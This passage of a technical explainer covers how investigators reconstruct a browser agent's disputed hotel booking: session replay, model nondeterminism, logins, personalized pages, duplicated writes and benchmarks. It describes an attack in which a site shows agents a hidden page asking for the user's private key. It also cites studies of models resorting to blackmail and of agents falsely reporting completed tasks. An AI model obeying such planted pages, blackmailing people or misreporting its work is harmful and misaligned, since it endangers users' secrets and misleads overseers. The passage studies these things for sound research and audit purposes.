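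The best remedy is to record more pages than the agent visits. The recorder can save pages linked from the agent's route, or several people can carry out the same task in different ways, but this has to happen on the day of the booking, while the site is still in the same state. *Weblica* avoids the problem in training by keeping only sessions that an agent can complete offline, but an investigator can't swap the session under investigation for an easier one. Replica sites, such as those in the WebArena benchmark, can respond to new actions because they have their own code and data, but the hotel's customer doesn't have the code or data for the hotel's site.

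Another approach is to give the new model the tool results from a past investigation in their original order, whatever tool calls it makes. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this "mock" replay. A report then compares the model's observations, inferences and final verdict with the original ones. A developer can run this on 50 past investigations to see what a model upgrade would change, without contacting any live system.

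Returning the recorded pages in order removes the error pages but brings back a problem from Mind2Web. If the new model requested the rate for 14 June, it would receive the page for 12 June, because that page came next in the recording. Mock replay is therefore most reliable until the new model's requests first differ from the recorded ones.

### The model may answer differently

Two runs of the same agent can differ even on identical pages. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can set the "temperature" to zero so the software always picks the most probable token. This reduces the variation but may not remove it, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting tiny rounding differences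 can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, does not guarantee the same output either. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a study of groups of communicating agents, a connection error stopped one of 192 runs partway. The researchers ran it again with the same model, prompts and seeds, but the output differed even in the part that the original run had completed. They kept the new run as a separate, complete attempt instead of attaching its ending to the old beginning. An investigator with half a browser session should do the same, because a spliced record would present decisions from two different runs as one session.

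Runs that use hosted models are even harder to repeat. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that a provider can change a model's weights, or change how requests are routed, without notice. The provider can also withdraw the model. An investigator then has to decide whether to replay the model's saved outputs or sample new ones.

### Serving the saved outputs

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, a system that replays an agent's run from saved outputs. During the original run, the system stores each model response under a hash of the whole request, which includes the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. It stores each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments.

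During replay, the agent's code runs again and repeats its requests. If a request has the same hash as a stored one, the system returns the stored response without contacting the model. Nakajima demonstrates this with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run has 671 logged events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. With all the responses stored, the run takes less than 30 seconds without access to a model, and two runs produce identical logs.

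ActiveGraph can replay strictly or permissively, like the servers that answer web requests. In permissive mode, it sends any request with no match to the live model and logs the answer as a new event. In strict mode, it compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. This can reveal, for example, that the agent's code reads the clock, because the time will differ from the original run. NovaFabric's "mocked" replay also stops when the run diverges.

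Nakajima calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible. Because the replay uses an existing log, it shows that the code around the model does the same thing when it receives the same answers, but not that the model would give those answers again.

For a browser agent, the hashes could also help check the fidelity of a replayed page, and few other checks are as strict. The model's request contains the page text or a screenshot, so a matching hash at some step means that the harness gave the model exactly the same input as in the original session.

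A mismatch is much less informative than a match, because a clock in the corner of the page, a new session token in its text or a single different pixel gives the request a completely different hash. Requests also usually repeat earlier steps, so one harmless difference can prevent every later request from matching while it remains in the history. An investigator could remove parts known to change before calculating the hashes, but a careless rule might also remove the price, which is the same risk as with loose request matching.

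A replay can also ignore the hashes and return the saved outputs by step number. This never produces a miss, but the agent will click "Reserve" regardless of what the page shows, so a smooth replay is not evidence that the pages are right.

"Forking" a run combines saved and new outputs. ActiveGraph copies the log up to a chosen event, rebuilds the agent's state from it and continues live from there. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the system takes the first 149 steps from storage and runs only the rest live. In the hotel case, an investigator could fork the session just before the agent decided to click "Reserve". Every new run would then start with the same history, and the runs would differ only from the disputed decision onward.

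### Live and controlled reruns

An investigator can sample new outputs from an agent on live or frozen pages. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter freezes the environment or sets rules for how the tools respond. If a live rerun ends differently, the cause may be the agent, the tools or both. A controlled replay holds the tools' behavior fixed. It needs a rule for requests that match no saved response, and the experimenter has to reset anything the agent changed before the next attempt.

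Khatchadourian used 2,957 recorded runs on two kinds of invented financial task to show that an agent can repeat itself in several senses. In one task, the agent receives a data error and has to decide whether to fix it, escalate it to a person or quarantine the data. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each of 50 such cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

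One of these cases was a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the data, but only one also called the tool that alerts a person. Conversely, in three cases from the other task, on suspicious transactions, the model GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time but did not always reach the same decision.

Some setups give much more consistent results. Qwen 2.5 7B, running on a local computer with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, made the same decision and used the same sequence of tools in all eight runs of each of the 50 transaction cases. Some of the agreement between decisions may be artificial, though, because the software filled in a default decision when it could not find a valid one in a model's answer, and the logs don't show when this happened.

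The number of runs also affects the result. Suppose an agent chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that k independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Three matching runs are therefore weak evidence that an agent always makes the same choice.

Newer models show a similar gap between decisions and the steps behind them. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 financial cases in July 2026. The measure this time was the average share of runs that gave the most common result for a case, which is always at least a third with three runs.

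| Model | Same decision | Same tools in the same order | Same tools, inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

Some of the differences in the last column are trivial, such as a reason worded differently. Others affect what information the model had. In three runs of one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision, but one run used a search phrase that found no earlier cases, while the other two found a record of 50. Similarly, two runs of the hotel agent could book the same room even though only one had read the cancellation terms.

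Agreement between runs also can't show that the log is complete. In a separate test, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each. The shortened records still agreed perfectly, and so did records with every call deleted. If the hotel agent's harness never logs scrolling, twenty runs can have identical logs that don't show whether the agent scrolled down to the terms.

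### What new runs say about the original decision

The log of the hotel session shows that the agent clicked "Reserve". New runs on the saved page estimate how often the agent would do so again, if the model, instructions and harness are unchanged. If the harness gives the model the current date, the investigator should set it to 3 June. Otherwise, an agent run in September may refuse to book a room for a night that has passed.

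The estimate is rough unless there are many runs. If the agent books the non-refundable room in all 20 runs, its true rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. If it does so in 7 of 20 runs, the true rate could be from about 15% to 59%.

A low error rate in new runs does not show that the agent read the page correctly in the original session. An agent that misreads the terms once in 100 bookings will misread them in about 100 of 10,000 bookings, and most complaints will be about those 100. The vendor therefore can't defend itself by showing that the agent reads the page correctly in 20 new runs.

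New runs are more informative when the investigator changes one thing and compares the results. Suppose the recording shows that "Free cancellation" changed to "Non-refundable" shortly before the click, and it is unclear which version the model received. The investigator forks the session before the decision and runs the agent 50 times on each version. The agent books the room in 46 of the runs with "Free cancellation" and 2 of the runs with "Non-refundable".

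The booking is 23 times as likely if the model received the earlier version (92% against 4%). This is good but not conclusive evidence that the agent acted on terms that the hotel later changed, because the agent sometimes books the non-refundable room too. A saved copy of the model's input would show which version it received, without any new runs.

The investigator may also want to know why the agent made its choice. The log might contain the sentence "This room is refundable, so I will book it", but a model's stated reason does not always drive its action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping the first part of a model's reasoning and regenerating the rest many times. In invented scenarios where models resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. They argue that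 a single sample of reasoning is not enough to tell what caused a decision.

An investigator could use the same method if the vendor saved the model's reasoning and the provider allows new outputs to continue from it. To test whether the sentence about the refund affected the booking, the investigator could generate many continuations, select those in which the model itself leaves the sentence out or writes something else, and see whether the agent still books the room. Macar and colleagues propose this instead of editing the sentence out, because they found that such artificial edits had small and unstable effects.

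All of these tests need the original model. If the provider has withdrawn it, the investigator can still replay the saved outputs but can't sample new ones. Running the model's successor on the saved room page would show only how the successor reads that page. A better model might get the terms right every time even if the original usually got them wrong.

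## Why can a logged-in or personalized page rarely be seen again?

Rerunning the agent helps only if the investigator has the room page as the agent received it. If the page was public and the same for everyone, a copy might still exist. But if the agent signed in as the customer and the hotel's site chose the price, terms or layout for that visit, anyone who opens the same address later, including the customer, may get a different page.

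### How a site remembers a login

Many sites recognize a logged-in customer by a session cookie, which holds a long random value. The server creates this value after checking the password and stores a copy with the customer's account.

Other sites store the information in the token itself. A common type, the JSON Web Token (JWT), has a header, a set of claims and a signature. The claims might give the customer's number and an expiry time of 14:30 on 3 June. The server calculates the signature with a secret key, so if someone changes the expiry time, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the token.

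Session cookies and tokens expire. Skyvern warns users of its browser agent that a saved login that worked last week may now lead to a login page. It recommends renewing logins for banks and healthcare portals before each batch of runs. An investigator who replays the hotel session in September can't expect a cookie from June to work on the live site.

Signing in again may require a second factor, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Some sites also compare the browser, operating system and network address with those of earlier logins, and require more proof of identity if the combination is new. An investigator who reruns the session live could therefore need this extra proof even with the right password.

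The customer could help with all of this, but the account has changed since 3 June. It now contains the disputed booking, and perhaps more loyalty points, a higher membership level or an expired discount. The site may also have recorded that the customer has already looked at room 204. Any of these could affect what the site shows.

### Recording behind a login

Recorded replay avoids the login because the replay server returns saved responses without checking who requested them. However, the browser that made the recording must have been signed in. If the customer gives the URL of the room's page to a public web archive, the archive's crawler requests the page without the customer's cookie and saves the login page or the public price.

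Some archiving services, such as the Internet Archive's Archive-It, let the crawler sign in with a username and password. This doesn't work on sites that use two-step authentication or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors), or that ask for the username and password on separate pages. Even when the crawler signs in, some of the pages it collects will not replay.

Webrecorder's Browsertrix lets a user log in to a site through a browser inside Browsertrix and save that browser's cookies and settings as a profile, which the crawler then starts from (Walsh, Wilkinson and Kreymer, 2024, *High Fidelity Web Archiving of News Sites and New Media with Browsertrix*). Archivists also use profiles to capture social media feeds that are unique to one user or even one browser session, and they can reopen a profile before a crawl to check that the login still works. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing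 business, can similarly save a browser agent's cookies and local storage so that the agent starts its next session already signed in.

According to Webrecorder, a crawl from a logged-in profile contains temporary session cookies but not the password. HTTP basic authentication, an older method, is riskier because the browser sends the username and password with its requests, and the crawler writes them to the archive. Webrecorder recommends using an account created only for archiving and changing its password or deleting it afterwards. That suits a library saving a news site but not the hotel's customer, because a new account would have no membership level or booking history and might get different prices.

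A crawler with the customer's profile still makes a new visit, so it records what the site sent to the crawler. To keep what the agent received, the recorder has to capture it from the agent's own browser. The ArchiveWeb.page extension can do this if the agent works in the customer's browser. According to Webrecorder's *Interactive Archiving In Your Browser*, the saved pages stay on the user's computer unless they share them.

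A page recorded in the right browser may still fail to replay. In the forum thread *Webscaper Regression Testing*, a developer reports that ArchiveWeb.page failed to record the login on sites that check it both on the server and in the browser. Another participant replies that archiving a login generally requires the options to save cookies and local storage, and recommends starting the recording after the login to keep the password out of it.

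A replay can need cookies even though the replay server ignores them, because the page's script runs again in the browser and checks for a login cookie. If the script doesn't find one, it may send the visitor to the login page, even if the recording contains the account page.

A login can also fail for one part of a page. *Recording a web session with 403 → JS auth → tokenized request*, another forum thread, describes a page that requests an image and gets a "403 Forbidden" response. A script then obtains a token, adds it to the image's address and requests the image again, this time successfully. On replay, the user saw only the 403 error. If the hotel's site loaded its cancellation terms this way, the panel could be blank on replay even though the agent saw the terms. The investigator can check for this by searching the recording for a second, successful response.

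### What breaks when someone removes the secrets

Attackers have taken over accounts by using logins saved in shared recordings. In October 2023, Cloudflare discovered an attack that used a token stolen from a support system at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Johnson explains in *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* that the attacker took HAR files from that system and used the session tokens in them to take over administrators' sessions at Cloudflare and other companies. WARC files and other archives can contain the same secrets. For example, ArchiveBox's *Security Overview* shows a readable session cookie in the saved headers of an archived page.

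Cloudflare responded with a free tool that removes session cookies and tokens from HAR files. Support staff sometimes need part of a token to find the fault, so for one of Cloudflare's own products the tool removes only the signature. The claims stay readable, but a server will no longer accept the token.

Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* describes a tool that replaces most cookies with the first few characters of a hash, removes the signatures from tokens and deletes the contents of many files, including images, fonts, scripts and stylesheets. The tool isn't designed to remove information about the user, so Okta recommends recording with a test account.

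| What the tool removes | Effect on replay | What an investigator can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookies | A script that looks for a login may show the login page | The pages and prices, if their responses remain |
| Token signatures | Often none, unless a script or a request depends on the full token | The user and expiry time in the claims |
| Scripts and stylesheets | The page looks wrong and its controls stop working | Any text and data left in other responses |

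Okta hashes cookie values instead of deleting them. The same value normally gives the same hash, so an investigator can see which requests belonged to one login without being able to use that login.

A copy meant for replay could replace each secret with a harmless value of the same form, using the same substitute in every request, response and storage entry. The page's script would then still find a cookie, and an address containing a token would still match its saved response. But this changes the record and the digests of the affected responses, so the customer should keep the original in encrypted storage and give most people the edited copy.

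Logging out after the recording also helps, because the server will usually reject the old session cookie. Some tokens keep working until they expire, so it is safer to wait until then before sharing the original file.

### One address, many pages

The web address for room 204 identifies the room the visitor wants. The server can also tailor the page to the visitor's identity, location, language and device. It may assign visitors to experiment groups, which get different versions of a page so that the company can compare their behavior. A recording includes the language setting and cookies that the browser sent, but the visitor's group may be stored only in the company's database.

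Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) measured how much prices can differ between people shopping for the same items at the same time. Groundwork, an advocacy group, ran five tests on the grocery delivery service Instacart in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union. In each test, volunteers chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts, and took screenshots of the prices. They chose store pickup where possible so that delivery to different homes would not affect the price.

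Of 437 volunteers, 193 sent in complete and correct data. In that data, 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway store in Washington, D.C. had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total for a whole basket varied by about 7% on average.

The researchers found that age, race, gender, income and earlier use of Instacart did not explain who got which price. One of the five tests ruled out location as a cause, because its 14 volunteers sat in the same conference room and the results looked the same as in the online tests. These findings fit Instacart's own account, reported by Fortune (2025), that the price tests were random and did not use personal data. Instacart ended the tests in December 2025.

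The volunteers were not a representative sample, and over half of the submissions were unusable, so the percentages may not hold for all Instacart customers. The five egg prices still show that one address can have several correct prices at once, and that knowing everything about a shopper may not be enough to tell which one they saw.

Rides are another example. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers in 18 US states compared prices on Uber and Lyft in March and April 2026 and found significant differences between customers who requested the same ride at the same time.

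#### Hotel prices

For *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints*, Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues (2017) used a program to search the hotel sites Booking.com, Hotels.com, HRS and Orbitz for one person staying one night. The program imitated different devices and sent its requests through different countries. For the location test, they compared only hotels that appeared in every search.

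Location affected prices on some sites. On Hotels.com, the median price was about €64 for searches through the United States and €106 for searches through Germany. On Orbitz, it was about €75 whichever country the search came from.

Devices mattered much less. The researchers imitated 332 real combinations of browser, screen, language and other settings, and collected over 4.3 million prices, including some from a car rental site. They found price differences between devices in about 1.12% of the results. Many of those differences were under one euro, which could be due to rounding or currency conversion. A few were larger. For example, switching from an Android phone's browser to Firefox on Windows changed the price by about 17% when it had an effect.

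These measurements are nearly a decade old, and the sites' pricing has probably changed since. More recent evidence on hotels is thinner. Hospitality Today's *OTAs caught overcharging travelers from Bay Area* summarizes an investigation by the news site SFGATE. The investigation found a Manhattan hotel room priced at $829 per night for users in San Francisco and as little as $318 for users in Phoenix and Kansas City, but one striking example doesn't show what is typical.

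Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Booking Partner Prices Are Customized* (2026) reports that some of Google's hotel results in the European Union now carry a notice that the booking site customized the price "based on factors such as your device type". A label like this doesn't prove that another device would get a different price. For *Avoid this one expensive mistake when booking a hotel*, the British consumer organization Which? checked ten "mobile exclusive" offers on Hotels.com and found that five cost the same on a laptop.

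#### Advertisements and chance

Many pages also auction their advertising space each time they load. Advertisers bid within a fraction of a second, and the winner's advertisement can bring its own scripts and trackers. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) measured the effect by visiting each site in its sample five times. The average number of different trackers found per site rose from 6.5 after one visit to 7.8 after five. If a late-loading advertisement pushed the hotel's "Reserve" button down and the agent clicked the wrong rate, a later visit with a smaller advertisement would show no sign of the problem.

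A page can differ between visits made with the same browser and settings. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) cites a 2023 study that visited 1.7 million pages with five setups and found that even identical setups gave different results.

### The auditor's visit a minute later

Suppose an auditor opens the page for room 204 at 14:06 on 3 June, one minute after the booking, and sees "Free cancellation". The auditor might conclude that the agent saw the same words and that the hotel recorded the wrong terms.

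The booking itself could have changed the page. If the agent took the last room at the cheaper, non-refundable rate, the site would offer the next visitor only refundable rooms. The agent and the auditor would then both have seen correct pages with different terms.

A different problem arises if the hotel is testing two offers and shows free cancellation to a random half of its visitors. An auditor with a fresh browser is assigned an offer at random, independently of the agent's assignment, so the auditor's visit leaves the chance that the agent saw "Free cancellation" at 50%. A hundred more visits would measure the split between the two offers more precisely, but they would not show which one the agent received.

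Repeated visits are more useful if they all agree. If 20 fresh browsers all show the same terms, up to about 14% of such visitors could still be getting something else, the same limit as for 20 matching runs of an agent. That limit applies only to visitors like those 20. If the hotel gives members special terms, 20 visits without a member's account won't show them.

The auditor can get better evidence by revisiting the page with the browser profile from the agent's session. Sites often store a visitor's experiment group in a cookie, so the old profile may get the same version of the page for as long as the experiment runs. However, using the old profile can't bring back a sold room or an earlier price.

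An auditor who later sees free cancellation on the same rate can still show that the hotel has offered those terms, even if this doesn't prove that the agent saw them. If the hotel's general cancellation policy is the same for everyone and its wording has not changed, the auditor may also be able to recover it from the live site or an archive.

The hotel may have better evidence than any visitor, because its servers could have logged the offer they sent to the agent. The terms can therefore sometimes be recovered without a capture from the session, but only if the hotel, which is the other side in the dispute, kept the right log and is willing to share it.

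### Pages that change when the visitor is an agent

Both the customer and the auditor are people, and a site may respond differently to an agent. Some agents identify themselves, for example with Web Bot Auth, an emerging method in which the agent's operator adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so the site can confirm who sent them. Other agents use an ordinary browser and don't announce themselves, so sites try to recognize them by other means.

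In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well this can work. They built a website that recorded details of each visitor's browser and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use, carried out about 1,000 trials each. The tasks were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

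The researchers then trained a program to identify whether a person or an agent had made a visit, and which agent. Using only browser details, such as screen size and fonts, the program had an F₁ score of 0.82, where 1 means no mistakes. This was partly because several agents had identical browsers. Using only the visitor's behavior, it scored 0.9994. For example, people typed much more slowly and irregularly than the agents, and some agents pasted whole texts at once. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

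The near-perfect score probably overstates how well the method would work on a real site. The program was trained and tested on visits by the same agents to the same pages, and all the people were students at one university. Agents can also change how they type and scroll. Still, a site has many signals it can use to tell current agents from people.

An auditor's browser may also differ from the agent's in ways that neither notices. Wang and colleagues found that Manus, an agent that runs on remote computers, reported Coordinated Universal Time as its time zone. Skyvern ran on a Mac alongside agents that reported Los Angeles time, but it reported New York time and a larger screen. A customer who repeats the visit at home could therefore show the hotel's site a different location or device than the agent did.

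When a site recognizes an agent, it may refuse the request or present a CAPTCHA. A block page in place of the hotel's cancellation policy could explain why the agent booked without reading the terms. Someone who later opens the policy in an ordinary browser will see it and may conclude that the agent never tried to read it. A script that repeats the agent's clicks could also get a different response than the agent did, because its timing and mouse movements differ.

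A site can also let the agent in but show it different content from what people see. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated this on an internal test website. People who opened a page saw ordinary software documentation, but when the server recognized an agent, it sent a page that asked for a private key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski tested the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three. A user who saw only the documentation would have had no reason to suspect anything.

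This was a small demonstration on a purpose-built site, using a coding tool instead of an agent that clicks through pages. It shows that such an attack is possible, but not how many real sites treat agents this way.

A site may show agents a different page without meaning to deceive them. A hotel might send agents a shorter page to reduce the load on its servers and leave out the cancellation terms by mistake. The customer would open the page, see the terms beside the price and blame the agent for ignoring them. A recording from the agent's browser would show that the terms were missing, but a recording of the customer's visit would wrongly support the complaint.

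To find out whether the hotel's site treats agents differently, an investigator could compare several visits by the agent with several by people, using the same kind of account and the same location. One visit of each kind isn't enough, since the pages could also differ because the site randomly shows visitors different versions. If the terms were missing from 19 of 20 agent visits and from none of 20 human visits, the site would almost certainly be responding to the agent or to something about its browser. But a test run in September would show how the site treats agents in September, and the hotel could have changed that since 3 June.

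## What happens when the session bought, sent or changed something?

An investigator can send agents to look at the hotel's pages as often as the site allows, but the dispute is about the click on "Reserve", and repeating that click on the live site makes another booking. Programmers call a step like this a write because it changes something on a server. Payments, emails and deletions are also writes, while a step that only fetches information is a read.

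### Repeating a purchase on the live site

Suppose the customer reruns the session on 5 June, two days after the original booking. By then the site may offer a different room, a different price or no room. If a similar room is available at the old rate, the agent books it, and the customer owes another $284 for two non-refundable nights.

The customer could instead skip the pages and resend the recorded booking request. Many sites reject such requests because the form contains a token, a random value that the server puts in a hidden field when it builds the booking page. The server keeps a copy and rejects any form without a valid token, which stops other websites from submitting forms in the customer's name. Some servers also accept each token only once, so that a double click doesn't book two rooms. The agent already used its token on 3 June, so a server with that rule would reject it now.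 A rerun that goes through the pages gets a new token, and the server treats the booking as a new purchase.

Some services let a client repeat a write safely by attaching an idempotency key, a label for one intended action. The server carries out each key at most once, however many copies of the request arrive. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key like this:

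k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

Here "payload" is the content of the request and "timestamp_bucket" is the period in which the agent sends it. If a booking request times out and the agent retries a few seconds later, the key will normally be the same, so the server makes only one booking. A rerun of the session two days later will probably fall in a different period, so the request gets a new key and the server makes another booking.

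In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a point saved before a write and let it continue. The agent duplicated the write in all ten trials. However, a server that tracked used approval tokens refused to accept them again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends recording irreversible effects and replaying them from the record instead of sending the requests again. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide a way to roll an agent back.

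### The saved confirmation page

Suppose an agent booked a hotel room on 3 June, and an investigator later examines the session using recorded replay. When the investigator clicks "Reserve", the browser sends the booking request to the replay server, which returns the saved confirmation page with the original booking number. The hotel receives nothing, and the card is not charged.

If the replay server ignores form data when it matches requests, the same confirmation may appear whatever the investigator types, even an invented name and card number. A script on the page might still reject a card number with too few digits, because that check runs in the browser, but the replay can't show whether the hotel would have accepted the card.

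This could mislead an investigator in the hotel dispute into thinking that the hotel switched the rate after the click. Suppose the room page offers a flexible rate beside the non-refundable one the agent chose. The investigator selects the flexible rate, clicks "Reserve", and gets a confirmation that reads "Non-refundable". The recording has only the confirmation for the agent's choice, and the replay server returns it even though the request is different. A server that compares the form data, as Playwright does, would report a miss.

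### Why a shopping cart needs the order of events

Comparing addresses and form data is still not enough when a page depends on what the visitor did earlier. Suppose an agent bought a kettle, and the recording contains these requests:

| Step | Request | Saved answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GET /cart` | Cart is empty |
| 2 | `POST /cart/add` with `item=kettle` | Kettle added |
| 3 | `GET /cart` | One kettle, $30 |
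| 4 | `POST /checkout` | Order confirmed |
| 5 | `GET /cart` | Cart is empty |

The browser sent the same request at steps 1, 3 and 5, but the shop's response changed with the contents of the cart. A replay server that always returns the first recorded response that matches shows an empty cart at step 3. If the page has no "Check out" button when the cart is empty, the replay can't continue.

The server could instead return the answers in their recorded order. This works as long as the replay repeats the original actions exactly. But if the investigator reloads the empty cart before adding anything, the server returns the next recorded answer, which shows a kettle already in the cart.

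A better rule takes earlier writes into account. The server answers a read only with a response that the recorder saved after the same list of writes that the browser has sent so far. Before step 2, the list is empty, so the cart stays empty however often the investigator reloads it. After step 2, the list contains the kettle, so the page shows one kettle for $30. If the investigator adds two kettles, no saved response matches the list, and the server reports a miss.

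This rule works only if the page changes solely in response to the visitor's actions, so the server still needs the recorded times for changes the site makes itself. The server must also distinguish writes from other requests. POST requests are often writes, but some sites use POST for searches, and a few badly designed ones change data in response to GET.

### Checking the network record without loading a page

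For some questions, the investigator can avoid these problems by reading the recorded requests directly. ServiceNow's benchmark WebArena-Verified scores agents this way. It is a corrected version of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on imitation websites. According to *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the scoring program needs only the agent's final answer, in a fixed format, and a HAR file of the browser's traffic. Researchers can therefore rescore an old run without restarting the websites.

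If a task involves reaching a page or changing something, the program looks for a particular request. ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* explains that it compares the address, the method and the status of the response, and can also compare headers and submitted form data. It can ignore volatile parameters such as session tokens. If the hotel task had been to book the flexible rate, the check could look like this:

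```
{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
  "expected": {
    "url": "https://hotel.example/bookings",
    "http_method": "POST",
    "post_data": {
      "room": "204",
      "checkin": "2026-06-12",
      "nights": "2",
      "rate": "flexible"
    },
    "response_status": 200
  }
}
```

If the recorded request has `nonrefundable` as its rate, the check fails. The check still works after the hotel redesigns its pages, as long as the request stays the same. The original WebArena checked for elements on the page, and a redesign can break those checks.

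ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* also lists what this method cannot check: how a page looked, whether particular text appeared on it, and what state its scripts were in. In the hotel dispute, the method couldn't show whether the cancellation terms were visible when the agent clicked.

#### The audit of WebArena

*WebArena Verified*, the 2025 paper on the new version, reports an audit of all 812 tasks. The researchers clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that did not fit their tasks. They also replaced simple text searches with comparisons that account for data type, so "Jan" and "January" now count as the same month. For the one baseline agent they tested, the changes reduced false negatives (successful runs scored as failures) by about 11%.

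The new version also removes some false positives. On some tasks that asked for data, an agent could pass the original check by reaching the right page without returning anything. It now has to return the data too.

The Hard subset is a selection of difficult tasks that costs less to run. The paper gives its size as 137 tasks, with a cost reduction of 83%, but ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* gives 258 tasks, of which 210 use one site and 48 use several. The paper's figure seems to describe a different selection from the one ServiceNow released. It is probably not a misprint, because 137 is 17% of the full 812 tasks, which fits the 83% saving. Anyone who downloads the subset now gets 258 tasks, and scores on the two selections are not comparable.

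The paper also reports that the benchmark checks a site's stored data when a task changes it. However, ServiceNow's *Evaluation* lists only checks of the agent's answer and of network requests, and a HAR file can't show what is in a server's database. So in the released version, an agent seems to pass such a task if its answer is correct and the right request received the right status.

### Why a success response doesn't settle what the server did

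A page with status 200 might read "Your card was declined", so an investigator should read the response as well as its status. Even a page with a booking number can mislead, because the hotel's site may pass the booking to another system that later rejects it. The server may also have made the booking twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents deal with such faults. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and social media, over a total of 25,930 runs. The models called tools instead of operating a browser, but a browser's requests can fail in the same ways. Li's software introduced faults and logged what each service did. For the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, this table shows how often a write took effect more times than it should have.

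| What the agent received | What the service did | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Carried out the request twice | 74% |
| Timeout | Carried out the request later | 56% |
| Error 500 | Carried out the request | 8% |
| Timeout | Carried out the request, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |

In the first row, the network delivered one request twice. The agent saw an ordinary success response and had no reason to investigate. A HAR file of a hotel booking with this fault could show one request and one confirmation, even though the hotel's database contains two bookings.

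The last row shows that strong models usually check whether a write took effect before they try again. This doesn't help when the original request is still on its way. Suppose a booking request times out, and the agent opens "My bookings" and finds nothing there. The request may never have arrived, or it may be waiting in a queue and go through in ten minutes. The agent can't tell which, and if it books again while the first request is queued, it will end up with two bookings.

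Li turns this argument into a proof that checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how late a request can take effect. Waiting before checking works if the limit is short. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes let agents complete 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait let them do so for only 84%. Idempotency keys worked better. When Li made them available for every write, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

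A session record has the same problem. If the recording stops before the delayed booking goes through, it looks the same whether the agent booked one room or two, so replaying it can't show which happened. The agent's report doesn't help much either, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate. To find out how many rooms the agent booked, the customer needs the hotel's booking records or a card statement, which would show either one or two charges of $284.

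### Replica sites

A replica site avoids many of these problems because it has its own server and database. An agent can put two kettles in the cart, pay for them and look at the cart again, and the server generates each response from its current data. Nobody pays real money, and the tester resets the site to its starting state afterwards.

*Surfer 2* (2025) describes WebArena as having six such sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, the code-hosting service GitLab, a map and Wikipedia. Several run the same software as real websites. The shop, for example, uses Magento, according to the AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified*. A test can also check the result of a write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes an example that checks whether the agent has added an item to the cart.

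REAL, a later benchmark, imitates 11 popular websites with pages that behave the same way on every run. This makes agents easier to compare, but the pages lack the faults of real networks and servers. *WAREX* added such faults to WebArena, REAL and one other benchmark, and agents completed significantly fewer tasks.

Replicas can also become incomplete. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia data. The older replicas also cover few kinds of website, a criticism that *WebArena-Pro* makes of reproducible benchmarks in general.

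#### How WebAnything rebuilds a site

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds replicas of real websites. An AI agent starts from a site's address and explores the site in a browser, saving the structure of the pages and their images and fonts. It also records each action together with what the page showed before and after it, in the form (oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). The system stores different states of the same address separately, such as a page with its menu closed and with it open.

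The agent then writes code and data that reproduce these observations. For example, if choosing "Free cancellation" shortened a list of hotels, the copy needs a filter that does the same. The agent can observe oₜ but not the server's full state sₜ or the rule F that produces the next state, so it has to infer F from the examples it has seen.

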